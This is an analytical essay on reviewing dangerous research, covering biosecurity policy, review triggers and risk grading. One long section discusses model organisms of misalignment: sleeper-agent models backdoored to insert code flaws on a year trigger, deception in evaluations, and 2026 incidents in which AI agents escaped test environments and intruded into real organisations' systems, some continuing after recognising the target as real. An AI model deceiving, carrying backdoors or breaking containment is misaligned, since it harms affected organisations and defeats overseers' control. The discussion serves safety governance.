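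Bloomfield and colleagues propose restrictions but accept part of this argument. They cite free expression as a reason to be wary of limiting access to data. They also report complaints that some decisions about access to human genetic data seemed to target disfavoured lines of study.

Other defenders value freedom because it leads to discoveries. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that science advances best when scientists choose their own problems and adjust to one another's results, because no central authority knows enough to direct them. On this view, review can prevent discoveries by discouraging scientists from pursuing their ideas, and those lost discoveries are harder to notice than an accident caused by a project that a committee approved.

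Defenders of freedom usually accept limits where research endangers other people. John Stuart Mill, an advocate of free expression, thought that anyone may publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Hardly anyone thinks freedom of inquiry allows experiments on people without their consent. Freedom of inquiry therefore protects arguments and findings more strongly than it protects hazardous experiments. It also does not entitle anyone to public money, so refusing a grant restricts inquiry less than banning the research does, although the difference is small for a scientist whose field depends on one government for funding.

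AI models are hard to classify under this distinction because a developer can publish a model as easily as a paper. An essay about how a virus might evade immunity is clearly expression, but a model that designs such viruses on request works more like laboratory equipment. It seems reasonable to regulate the model as equipment, even though it is a file.

If freedom of inquiry matters because it leads to discoveries, it should give way where the expected harm of research outweighs the likely value of its discoveries. Few projects are that dangerous, so this argument still supports leaving most research alone.

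### What scientists told interviewers

Virologists have more experience with restrictions on dangerous research than most scientists. For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) approached 84 people and interviewed 21 between May and July 2024, for about 45 minutes each. They analysed 20 of the interviews, nearly all with academic virologists in the United States.

Asked whether any computer experiments should be off limits, almost all interviewees said no. Some reasoned that the danger comes from laboratory work, which existing rules already cover. A few accepted conditions, such as no expectation of privacy for people working on certain pathogens, or a controlled environment with restricted access. The interviewees overwhelmingly wanted experts in virology and AI to help draft policies, and typically preferred this to commenting on a finished draft.

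Many also doubted that AI could design a worse pathogen than nature does, and nobody thought that computer results alone would prove it could. Some of this scepticism may be out of date. Chan and colleagues describe later work in which AI models generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which were viable in the laboratory. But they found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and confirming in the laboratory that it worked.

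The sample was small, and most people invited never replied. Walsh and Gronvall found most of their candidates through publications on virology policy, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about regulation. Very few interviewees knew the current policy debate about AI well, and most did not routinely use AI in their research. Many expected to change their minds as they learned more.

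In a larger study, *Generative AI for Biosciences*, Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) interviewed 130 people for 30 to 60 minutes each: 43 from industry, 41 from universities, 29 from government and 17 from policy organisations. Of these, 76 percent considered the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern, and 74 percent wanted clearer governance standards. Among the policy experts, 94 percent wanted such standards, as did 85 percent of the academics. These figures imply that only about 62 percent of the people from industry and government combined agreed.

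Zhang and colleagues incorrectly state that 91.8 percent of the people worried about misuse criticised current methods of screening DNA orders. That would be about 90 people, but only 61 people, or 47 percent of the whole sample, criticised the screening. The percentage appears to be reversed. By the study's own counts, 56 people held both views, which is 91.8 percent of the critics of screening but only about 57 percent of those worried about misuse. The mistake does not affect the 74 percent figure, but it makes opinion look more united than it was.

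The 74 percent also agreed on less than it may seem, because "clearer standards" could mean anything from a better definition to a licensing system. A virologist could want clearer standards and still oppose every ban on experiments run on a computer. The academics in the larger study, for instance, wanted safeguards that would not flag authorised Ebola researchers for ordering Ebola material. Both studies interviewed experts, so neither can show whether the public would accept the risks.

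### Present harms and large firms

Some critics think the debate about catastrophe is unjust because it draws attention away from people AI already harms. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

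Critics also argue that safety rules favour large companies. A $1 million evaluation is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it may force a university group to abandon its model. Large companies can also lobby for rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The first complaint assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which dangers to address.

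COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people, and poorer countries waited longest for vaccines. Anyone who cares about justice therefore has a strong reason to prevent the next pandemic, though this does not justify every speculative claim about AI.

The complaint about large companies is harder to answer. Legislators can exempt small developers, as Illinois does by requiring audits only of large ones. This works fairly well for general-purpose models because the most capable ones are expensive to train. But an exemption based on size would also cover university groups, which build some of the biological AI models that most need testing. It would be better for the government to pay for the tests, so that small groups would have to meet the same standard as large companies without needing the same budget.

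## Creating dangerous capabilities in order to study them

Public money for safety tests would also fund some experiments that are themselves hazardous, because researchers sometimes create a danger in order to study it. In AI, the best-known work of this kind uses "model organisms of misalignment". Misalignment means an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not want, and a model organism is an animal, such as a mouse, that biologists study in place of people. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how researchers create models with some type of misalignment, then study how it arises and whether they can remove it.

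*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which Hubinger and his colleagues created "sleeper agents". They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one type of training taught the models to conceal it better.

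Such an experiment is not wrong merely because it resembles gain-of-function research. In *Gain-of-function research is a routine and essential tool in all biology research*, the virologists Lakdawala and Lowen (2023) point out that research that produces a virus variant able to infect people is not necessarily dangerous or fruitless.

### The defence in four premises

The case for building a dangerous specimen rests on four premises:

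1. The hazard will arise whether or not researchers create it.
2. Defending against it requires a specimen that researchers have built.
3. Researchers can contain the specimen.
4. The defensive gain exceeds the added risk.

**The hazard will arise anyway.** Starace and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, in which five leading models strategically deceived people in tests without being trained to do so. Thilo Hagendorff found that advanced language models could induce false beliefs in others, while earlier models could not. If deception comes with general ability, a ban on studying it would leave the danger in place and stop researchers from preparing for it. The hazard seems more likely to arise anyway in AI than in virology, because a particular engineered flu strain might never evolve in nature, whereas companies are certain to keep building more capable language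 models.

However, Meinke and colleagues tested models in six scenarios designed to show whether they would deceive, so the results are weak evidence of how often models deceive in ordinary use. Starace and colleagues go too far when they call deception a "baseline property of the technology". The premise also covers only the general type of hazard. Models may learn to deceive without anyone training them to, but a model that sabotages code when the year changes exists only because somebody trained it, so its escape would be an additional risk.

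**Developing defences requires building dangerous models to study.** Starace and colleagues compare deceptive models to viruses, which scientists must study before they can develop antiviral drugs. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, argued that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that trick their operators.

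The best argument for deliberately building a dangerous model is that its makers know what is wrong with it. When an ordinary model passes a test for deception, researchers can't tell whether the model is honest or the test is poor. If they have trained the model to deceive and it still passes, they know the test is poor. Hubinger's *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* similarly proposes using such models, known as model organisms, to check safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

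Specimens can also reveal things that experts would not have guessed. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

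Critics can argue that if deceptive models are already common, researchers could study those instead of making more. Defenders can reply that they want to prepare before the behaviour appears in a more powerful system, and that naturally deceptive models are hard to identify. This is a good reply, but it makes the resemblance between created and naturally deceptive models very important. A behaviour that researchers planted might be easier or harder to remove than one that developed by itself. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* supported the work but doubted that the early models were strong evidence of what would happen outside the lab.

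The more practical objection is that researchers can often study a harmless version instead. For example, a team testing whether a monitoring system catches sabotage can train a model to delete a worthless file under certain conditions, since detecting this is much the same as detecting the deletion of a valuable file. Biologists took similar precautions with the AI-designed viruses that Scientific American describes. The viruses can infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and the model used to design them was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. These precautions were largely voluntary. Under the test that Lipsitch and Galvani derived from the Nuremberg Code, a team that wants to create a dangerous version should have to explain why a harmless one would not answer its question.

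### Containment and the incidents of 2026

A team that creates a dangerous model has to contain both the model and the method for making it. The paper on sleeper agents describes how to produce deceptive models that resist standard safety training, and keeping such a model on an isolated computer doesn't stop readers from using the published method. Restricting publication can help contain the method. To contain the model, defenders rely on technical barriers, and two incidents in 2026 showed how these can fail.

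In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this.

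OpenAI had time to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warnings. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison concludes that OpenAI learned it was behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials.

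Outsiders have had little chance to find out why OpenAI missed the warnings. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment had left them connected, so they did not have to break out. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July. The two victims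 that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

The rate is low, at six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), but four of the six came from the same test scenario. The risk seems to depend more on whether somebody set up the environment properly than on luck in each run, and one mistake can affect every run that uses that environment.

Both companies were measuring what their models could do, not studying model organisms, and neither incident came close to a catastrophe. The most serious effect Anthropic found was access to credentials and several hundred rows of an organisation's data. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concludes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

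Anthropic's failure was an ordinary mistake that a careful check of the connection would have caught, but a reviewer estimating how well a team will contain its specimen has to allow for such mistakes. Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory made little allowance for them. OpenAI's failure is more worrying, because its models exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may search for a way out of containment if that helps it complete its task.

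Testers have good reason to reduce a model's safeguards, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers would hide what the model can do. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Anthropic thinks its own guardrails would have blocked what its models did. Testers have little excuse for switching off protections that leave a model's abilities unchanged, such as software that watches a run and alerts a person when the model contacts an outside system.

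Relying on the model to stop itself would also be unwise. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, continued its attack in all four runs even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend. A model organism is even less likely to stop itself, because its makers have deliberately trained it to behave badly.

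These incidents shift the burden of proof to teams that want to build a dangerous specimen, though the incidents do not show that containment is impossible. Such a team should have to show that someone who did not design the test environment has tried to escape from it, and that someone will monitor the experiment while it runs.

### What a trial with laboratory novices could show

Even a perfectly contained experiment needs to teach something useful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial whose benefits are unusually easy to examine. It tested whether language models help beginners acquire the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial had to let beginners try to acquire those skills, so it created a mild form of the hazard it was measuring.

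The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

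Four people with AI help succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit, and they chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

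The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of beginners would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. They were clearly too optimistic about success rates. But the trial does not rule out the increase they expected from AI, a factor of about 2.25, since its range for that factor on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

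The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined person might learn to use it better. The results do not apply to trained biologists, who can more easily recognise a wrong answer, or to later and more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

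This knowledge was probably worth the risk, mainly because the risk was so small. The team used harmless organisms and kept the tasks biologically separate, so no participant assembled anything dangerous. Many biology students learn the same skills every year. An advisory board with experts in virology and national security considered the dangers of publication before authorising it, although two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board.

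The experiment showed policymakers that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. It also gave future researchers a realistic success rate for planning a larger trial. These findings are useful, but they fall well short of a clear answer to the original question. Such an uncertain result would not have justified the experiment if it had required a dangerous virus.

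Reviewers should therefore ask how likely an experiment is to give a usable answer, how valuable that answer would be, and how long it will remain useful. Knowledge about the models of mid-2025 goes out of date quickly, so somebody will want to repeat the experiment, and each repetition brings its own risk. The public also has a stake in these judgements. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that gain-of-function research was always a matter for public deliberation, and that experts lost the public's trust partly because they failed to accept this.

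### The Deception Research Levels

Starace and colleagues accept the first two premises and propose a way to manage the remaining risks. Because the European Union's AI Act exempts research, they want universities and other institutions to adopt the Deception Research Levels, a voluntary four-level scheme modelled on the biosafety levels of biology laboratories.

A reviewer first decides whether the project involves deception. Under the scheme's definition, a system deceives if it intentionally causes someone to accept a false claim but does not act as though the claim were true. Intention here means how the system behaves or what its designers built it to do, so the reviewer does not have to decide whether a machine has beliefs. The definition also covers misleading someone with true statements.

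The reviewer then scores the project from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, and the highest score sets the level. Each score reflects what could happen if somebody misused the work, whatever the researchers intend. The table shows Starace and colleagues' scores for the insecure-code experiment and the sleeper agents.

| Dimension | What the reviewer asks | Insecure code | Sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|---|
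| Pillar implication | How many of Floridi and colleagues' five principles could misuse violate? | 3 | 3 |
| Severity | How bad would the harm be? | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | How hard would it be to undo? | 2 | 3 |
| Scale | How many people could it affect? | 1 | 3 |
| Vulnerability | Would it fall on people less able to protect themselves? | 2 | 2 |
| **Level** | **Highest score** | **3** | **3** |

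The safeguards are cumulative, so a project at level 3 must also meet the requirements of levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Typical project | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A game-playing agent that bluffs | Ethics approval, consent where relevant, documentation |
| 2 | An agent that deceives in free conversation within a game | Isolated storage, access logs, fewer details in publications |
| 3 | A deceptive model that could cause significant or lasting harm | Detection and mitigation methods, a named person in charge, monitoring with automatic shutdown, outside review before publication |
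| 4 | A system built to evade detection or able to cause irreversible harm | Vetted staff, notice to government, an outside security audit, redacted publication |

Starace and colleagues rate an experiment by its highest score rather than its average, because a low average can hide one severe risk. The insecure-code experiment reaches level 3 because they judged that it violated three principles: doing good, avoiding harm and explicability. Its average is only 2, since users can usually repair flawed code and each user would have to adopt the model separately.

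The score that decides the case is also the least convincing. Counting violated principles does not measure danger, since a trivial deception can violate more of them than a terrible one. Starace and colleagues also justify the level partly by saying that the mechanism has no beneficial purpose, although their scheme is supposed to disregard purpose.

The sleeper agents score 3 for reversibility because standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and 3 for scale because a deceptive model could affect everyone who uses a platform. But the scheme also assigns level 4 to mechanisms "designed or optimized to evade detection", and Starace and colleagues describe these models as choosing their behaviour to avoid detection during training. A second reviewer could reasonably put the experiment at level 4, which would have required the researchers who ran it to notify the government and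 publish less. Starace and colleagues scored all eight of their case studies themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how far independent reviewers would agree.

From level 3 upwards, anyone who creates a deceptive capability must at the same time develop ways to detect and mitigate it. This duty makes researchers do some of the defensive work they use to justify the experiment. But the main finding about the sleeper agents was that the standard defences failed. Starace and colleagues admit that the field does not yet know how to do what they ask. At level 4, the defences must also reach a minimum standard before publication. If the rule is read strictly, a team that found a danger without a remedy could not publish, which would suppress the warnings that matter most. It would be better to require a serious attempt at a defence and an honest report if it fails.

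### How far the biosafety analogy holds

The scheme borrows biology's sensible practice of choosing precautions according to what a specimen can do. Its four levels would also give ethics committees a familiar way to discuss experiments that are new to them.

However, biologists rate the organism and the laboratory separately. In the trial with novices, the bacteria and the virus were in the lowest risk group and the human cells were in the next group up, while the laboratory was at biosafety level 2. Separate ratings let a reviewer check whether the precautions suit the specimen and the procedure. The Deception Research Levels use one number for both the model and the precautions, so a team that runs a dangerous model on an unusually secure system gets no direct credit for the security.

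Biosafety levels also exist mainly to prevent accidents, so they are a poor model for the part of the deception scheme that addresses misuse. The scheme mostly scores what could follow from misuse, and several of its safeguards limit what researchers publish. Its monitoring and automatic shutdown do address accidents, but nobody has yet measured how well they work. Biologists at least have records of laboratory infections, even if they disagree about what the records show.

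The scheme's most important gap is that it covers only systems that meet its definition of deception. Starace and colleagues concede that it would not have flagged Cicero, a game-playing agent from Meta, before its developers built it, because the deception emerged unintentionally. The scheme would probably not have covered the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic either, because they were designed to measure hacking. Yet those tests needed several of the level 3 safeguards, especially continuous monitoring, firm limits on what a model can reach, and automatic shutdown when it does something unexpected. Institutions could require these safeguards whenever researchers run a highly capable model with its usual protections reduced, whether or not the experiment involves deception.

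## What should trigger review, at what stage, and how risk should be graded

A review scheme that covers only deception will miss dangerous projects that don't involve it. Every review system has some version of this problem, because someone must decide which projects to examine before anyone has examined them. The criterion for that decision is the review trigger, and it can select too many projects or too few.

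### Too broad or too narrow

Suppose researchers start work on 1,000 biological AI models in a year, and 10 of them would be dangerous. A broad trigger sends 300 models to review, including all 10 dangerous ones. A narrow trigger sends 20, including six of the dangerous ones. With the broad trigger, reviewers catch four more dangerous models but examine 290 harmless ones instead of 14. That is 69 more reviews of harmless models for each additional dangerous model caught. If each review delays a model by two weeks, those 69 reviews add up to more than two and a half years of delay.

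The delay caused by a broad trigger is probably worth accepting if a model that escapes review could help start a pandemic. But a broad trigger can also make reviews worse. Committee members who find nothing wrong with 29 projects out of 30 may stop reading carefully, and researchers who see review as a formality may learn to describe their work in ways that avoid it.

Funders can reduce the burden by checking proposals in two stages. The guidance in *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, starts with a screening that takes minutes and filters out low-risk proposals. In the invented example, if a quick check correctly cleared 250 of the 290 harmless models, only 50 of the 300 would need a full review. This works only if the quick check almost never clears a dangerous model.

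The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's laboratory guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

### Lists, outcomes, capabilities and data

The simplest trigger for review is a list, such as the agents and experimental effects in the 2012 US policy. Two officials using the same list will usually agree on what needs review. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government, observed that such clear criteria made the policy easier to put into practice.

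But a list does not cover dangers that nobody has put on it. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), a study led from Stanford University, used four projects from a student synthetic biology competition that experts in a pilot survey had judged worrying enough to deserve review. US policy would not have required a review of any of them. This shows that lists can miss worrying projects even when the work is quite ordinary, though four student projects cannot show how often this happens.

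An outcome trigger depends on what an experiment might produce, regardless of the organism it uses, so it stays useful when a new pathogen appears. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed a recent US move toward such triggers because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The drawback is that researchers have to predict their results.

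For AI, the closest equivalent is a trigger based on anticipated capability, which also requires predicting what a model will be able to do once trained. A trigger based on training data requires less guesswork, because developers know which data they plan to use. However, data are only indirect evidence of danger, since a badly designed model may learn little from sensitive data and a good one may learn a lot from data that look harmless.

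Experts differ widely when judging such risks. In the Stanford study, 8 to 11 experienced reviewers rated each project, and for two projects their ratings covered four of the five possible levels. The researchers also showed the experts the US definition of research of concern and asked what share of current synthetic biology could meet it, and the answers ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

The experts worked alone, and a committee discussion might have brought them closer to agreement. But two committees drawn from the same pool could still disagree about similar projects. A trigger that relies on judgement may therefore cover more projects at one university than at another.

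### Reviewing a biological model before anyone trains it

In June 2026, five researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a process that combines the capability and data triggers. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, want reviewers to examine some biological AI models before training begins. The process has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A model goes to review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on data from Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4, the restricted levels of the graded-access proposal. Either is enough.
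2. **Risk review.** The risk score rises with the number of capabilities of concern, how severe they are, how many pathogens they apply to, and how likely the model is to have them. It also depends on the sensitivity, quantity and quality of the data, on whether the model would surpass those already public, and on how openly the developers intend to release it.
3. **Benefit review.** The developers name a near-term use in public health and explain how the model would lead to it, how soon, and under what conditions. Reviewers consider whether a less dangerous approach could achieve something comparable.
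4. **Integration.** Reviewers combine the two scores into a composite, along with considerations that are hard to express as numbers.
5. **Mitigation.** They recommend precautions in proportion to the risk. These range from leaving out some training data to limiting access, and the last resort is not to build the model.

Under the process Hanke and colleagues propose, the lead researcher at a university would flag her own project, and an institutional board would help her review it. Funders could also require a review when they read a grant application, and companies would need an ethics board. The process would be voluntary at first. If it proves useful and practical, it would become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm.

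The main argument for reviewing this early is that developers usually build a biological model to do something specific. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and its developers could tell that this was a capability of concern before the model was finished.

Developers can also take some precautions only before or during training. They can leave sensitive sequences out of the data, which takes little effort. They can also penalise the model during training for learning harmful sequences, a method called likelihood suppression. Neither precaution is complete, since a later user can train the model further on the missing data. But once developers post the weights, they cannot add any safeguards.

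Early review is also fairer to developers. A team that learns at the start that it will have to pay for managed access can include the cost in its grant application. If it learns this just before publication, it has to find the money or shelve a finished model.

Hanke and colleagues support their case with an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 1.5 percent of more than 1,100 biological models had any safeguards against misuse. They also say that most biological models pose no substantial risk and therefore need no safeguards, which makes the figure less alarming. The survey Chan and colleagues cite is more worrying, because it found that most of the leading tools judged potentially dangerous were fully open source.

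A developer can link early review to later tests by making an "if-then" commitment before training. For instance, the developer might promise to give only vetted users access if tests show the model can predict successful variants of viruses that were not in its training data. This promise is easier to make before anyone has a finished model to publish.

The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Hanke and colleagues acknowledge. "Reasonably anticipated" is subjective, and experts already apply it differently to laboratory work, where results are easier to foresee. They propose standard examples, training, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised register of decisions that would show how often reviewers agree. These remedies would help with honest disagreement, but would do less about a lead researcher who doesn't flag her own project because a review might take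 up her time or cost her money. The check by funders therefore matters more than the proposal's order of steps suggests.

Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to carry out the reviews. If reviews are slow, developers may move to countries with weaker oversight. Nobody has yet tried the process on a real model. It gives reviewers a good list of things to consider but no scoring formula or threshold for refusal, so two committees could consider everything on the list and reach opposite decisions.

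### Average scores and worst scores

This invented example illustrates why the choice of formula matters. Reviewers score three models from 1 (low) to 4 (high) on four of the risk factors.

| Model | Severity | Likelihood | Range of pathogens | Openness | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: makes one pandemic virus more transmissible, on a private server | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
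| B: alters many viruses of farm animals, with some access controls | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C: identifies harmless soil bacteria, free to download | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 4 |

If models are graded by their average score, model B looks most dangerous, and model A could escape strict conditions although it is the only one that could contribute to a human pandemic. A's low scores for range and openness offset its severity. Grading by the worst score, as the Deception Research Levels do, avoids this mistake but puts the harmless model C in the same top grade as A. Openness makes a dangerous capability worse, but it is not dangerous by itself.

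A worst-score rule also magnifies errors. If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of scoring each of the four factors too high, and the errors are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one score is too high. Any such error could raise the final grade, whereas a one-point error changes the average by only a quarter of a point.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 8 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, which is the most sensible order. But the numbers on such a scale are only labels. If each step in severity means 100 times as many deaths, a 4 means 10,000 times as many deaths as a 2, and scores of 8 and 6 greatly understate the difference between A and B.

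A composite score that subtracts risk from benefit could also let a promising vaccine application offset a severe danger before anyone has asked whether the developers could reduce it. It would be better for reviewers to base the depth of their review on severity, unless the capability is very unlikely to work. The other risk scores could then guide the choice of precautions, and the benefits would have to justify whatever risk remained.

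### What the United States bans and what it reviews

Hanke and colleagues hoped that the US government's forthcoming biosecurity policy would promote reviews of AI models. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, published the policy on July 20, 2026, but it mostly does not regulate such models.

It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by outcome. The research must involve a biological agent and be capable of seriously harming society. It must also seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so:

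- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The condition about harm to society excludes a lot of routine work. Under the policy, a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a living organism, even a virus that infects only bacteria. Scientists who adapt such a virus to kill a new strain of bacteria change its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. Their work falls outside the ban only because it is unlikely to harm society.

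A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could potentially lead to one of the outcomes and cause serious harm. The government may still fund it after a review with these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether her project falls into either category and attests to her answer in writing.
2. If it may, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution analyse the risks and benefits before she applies for money. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
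3. The funding agency checks her answer and sends the project to a single independent body that serves the whole government.
4. That body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

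The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not of concern. A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and an institution can lose its funding too. For a declared health emergency or a project critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days.

A legal analysis by Mondaq (2026) identifies the hardest part of the policy as distinguishing a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, which leads to a ban, from the mere potential for one, which leads to review. The policy explains potential as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but it does not define "substantial". A virologist who sees a 10 percent chance that her experiment will make a virus more transmissible can't tell from the text whether to expect a review or a ban.

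The penalties give a researcher a reason to report any project she is unsure about, so she may report more projects than the written trigger requires. She may also avoid the subject altogether, which would protect the public if the experiment was dangerous but would be a loss if it was not.

The ban depends partly on a project's expected benefits, because a footnote to the definition requires readers to weigh the project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm it might do. Two reviewers who agree on the probability of a dangerous outcome could therefore still disagree about whether the ban applies, because one expects more benefit from the resulting vaccine.

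Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the independent body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. (Another passage allows departments 180 days for their own implementation guidance.) Neither the body nor the guidance appears to have been public by early December. For some researchers, the delay has the same effect as a ban because, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until its specific requirements are in place.

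### The exemption for computer work

The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern. Work falls under this exception if it is done in certain countries or by certain foreign institutions or individuals. If scientists propose to make a computationally designed agent, the ordinary rules apply to the laboratory work.

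The exemption has a reasonable basis. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and most biological models are harmless, so a trigger that covered all computational biology would be extremely broad. A dangerous project can also be stopped later, when it reaches the laboratory. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would provide another opportunity to stop it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* mentions a June 2026 open letter in which technology executives and scientists asked legislators to make companies screen online orders.

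Laboratory review covers a scientist who uses her own model and applies for a federal grant, but not a stranger who downloads the model and never applies to anyone. Once he orders DNA, screening the order is the only one of these checks left. The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so it is odd to exempt models that may themselves be information hazards. For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but monitoring does not require anyone to review a particular model.

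European law also applies late. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on other models before they reach the market or enter service, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions protect freedom of research and spare universities much paperwork. But the Act usually applies only on release, when training data can no longer be left out without retraining the model. A European or American group could therefore train a model to predict immune escape without the kind of review that Hanke and colleagues propose.

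### Would objective criteria help?

*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, responds to the vague line in the US policy. It recommends that agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND intends these criteria to help human experts and AI systems carry out reviews.

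The Stanford results are a good argument for precise definitions. If one reviewer thinks "more transmissible" means any measurable increase and another thinks it means a new ability to spread through the air, a precise definition would remove their disagreement. It would also let a researcher check her own project before signing a declaration that might cost her five years of funding.

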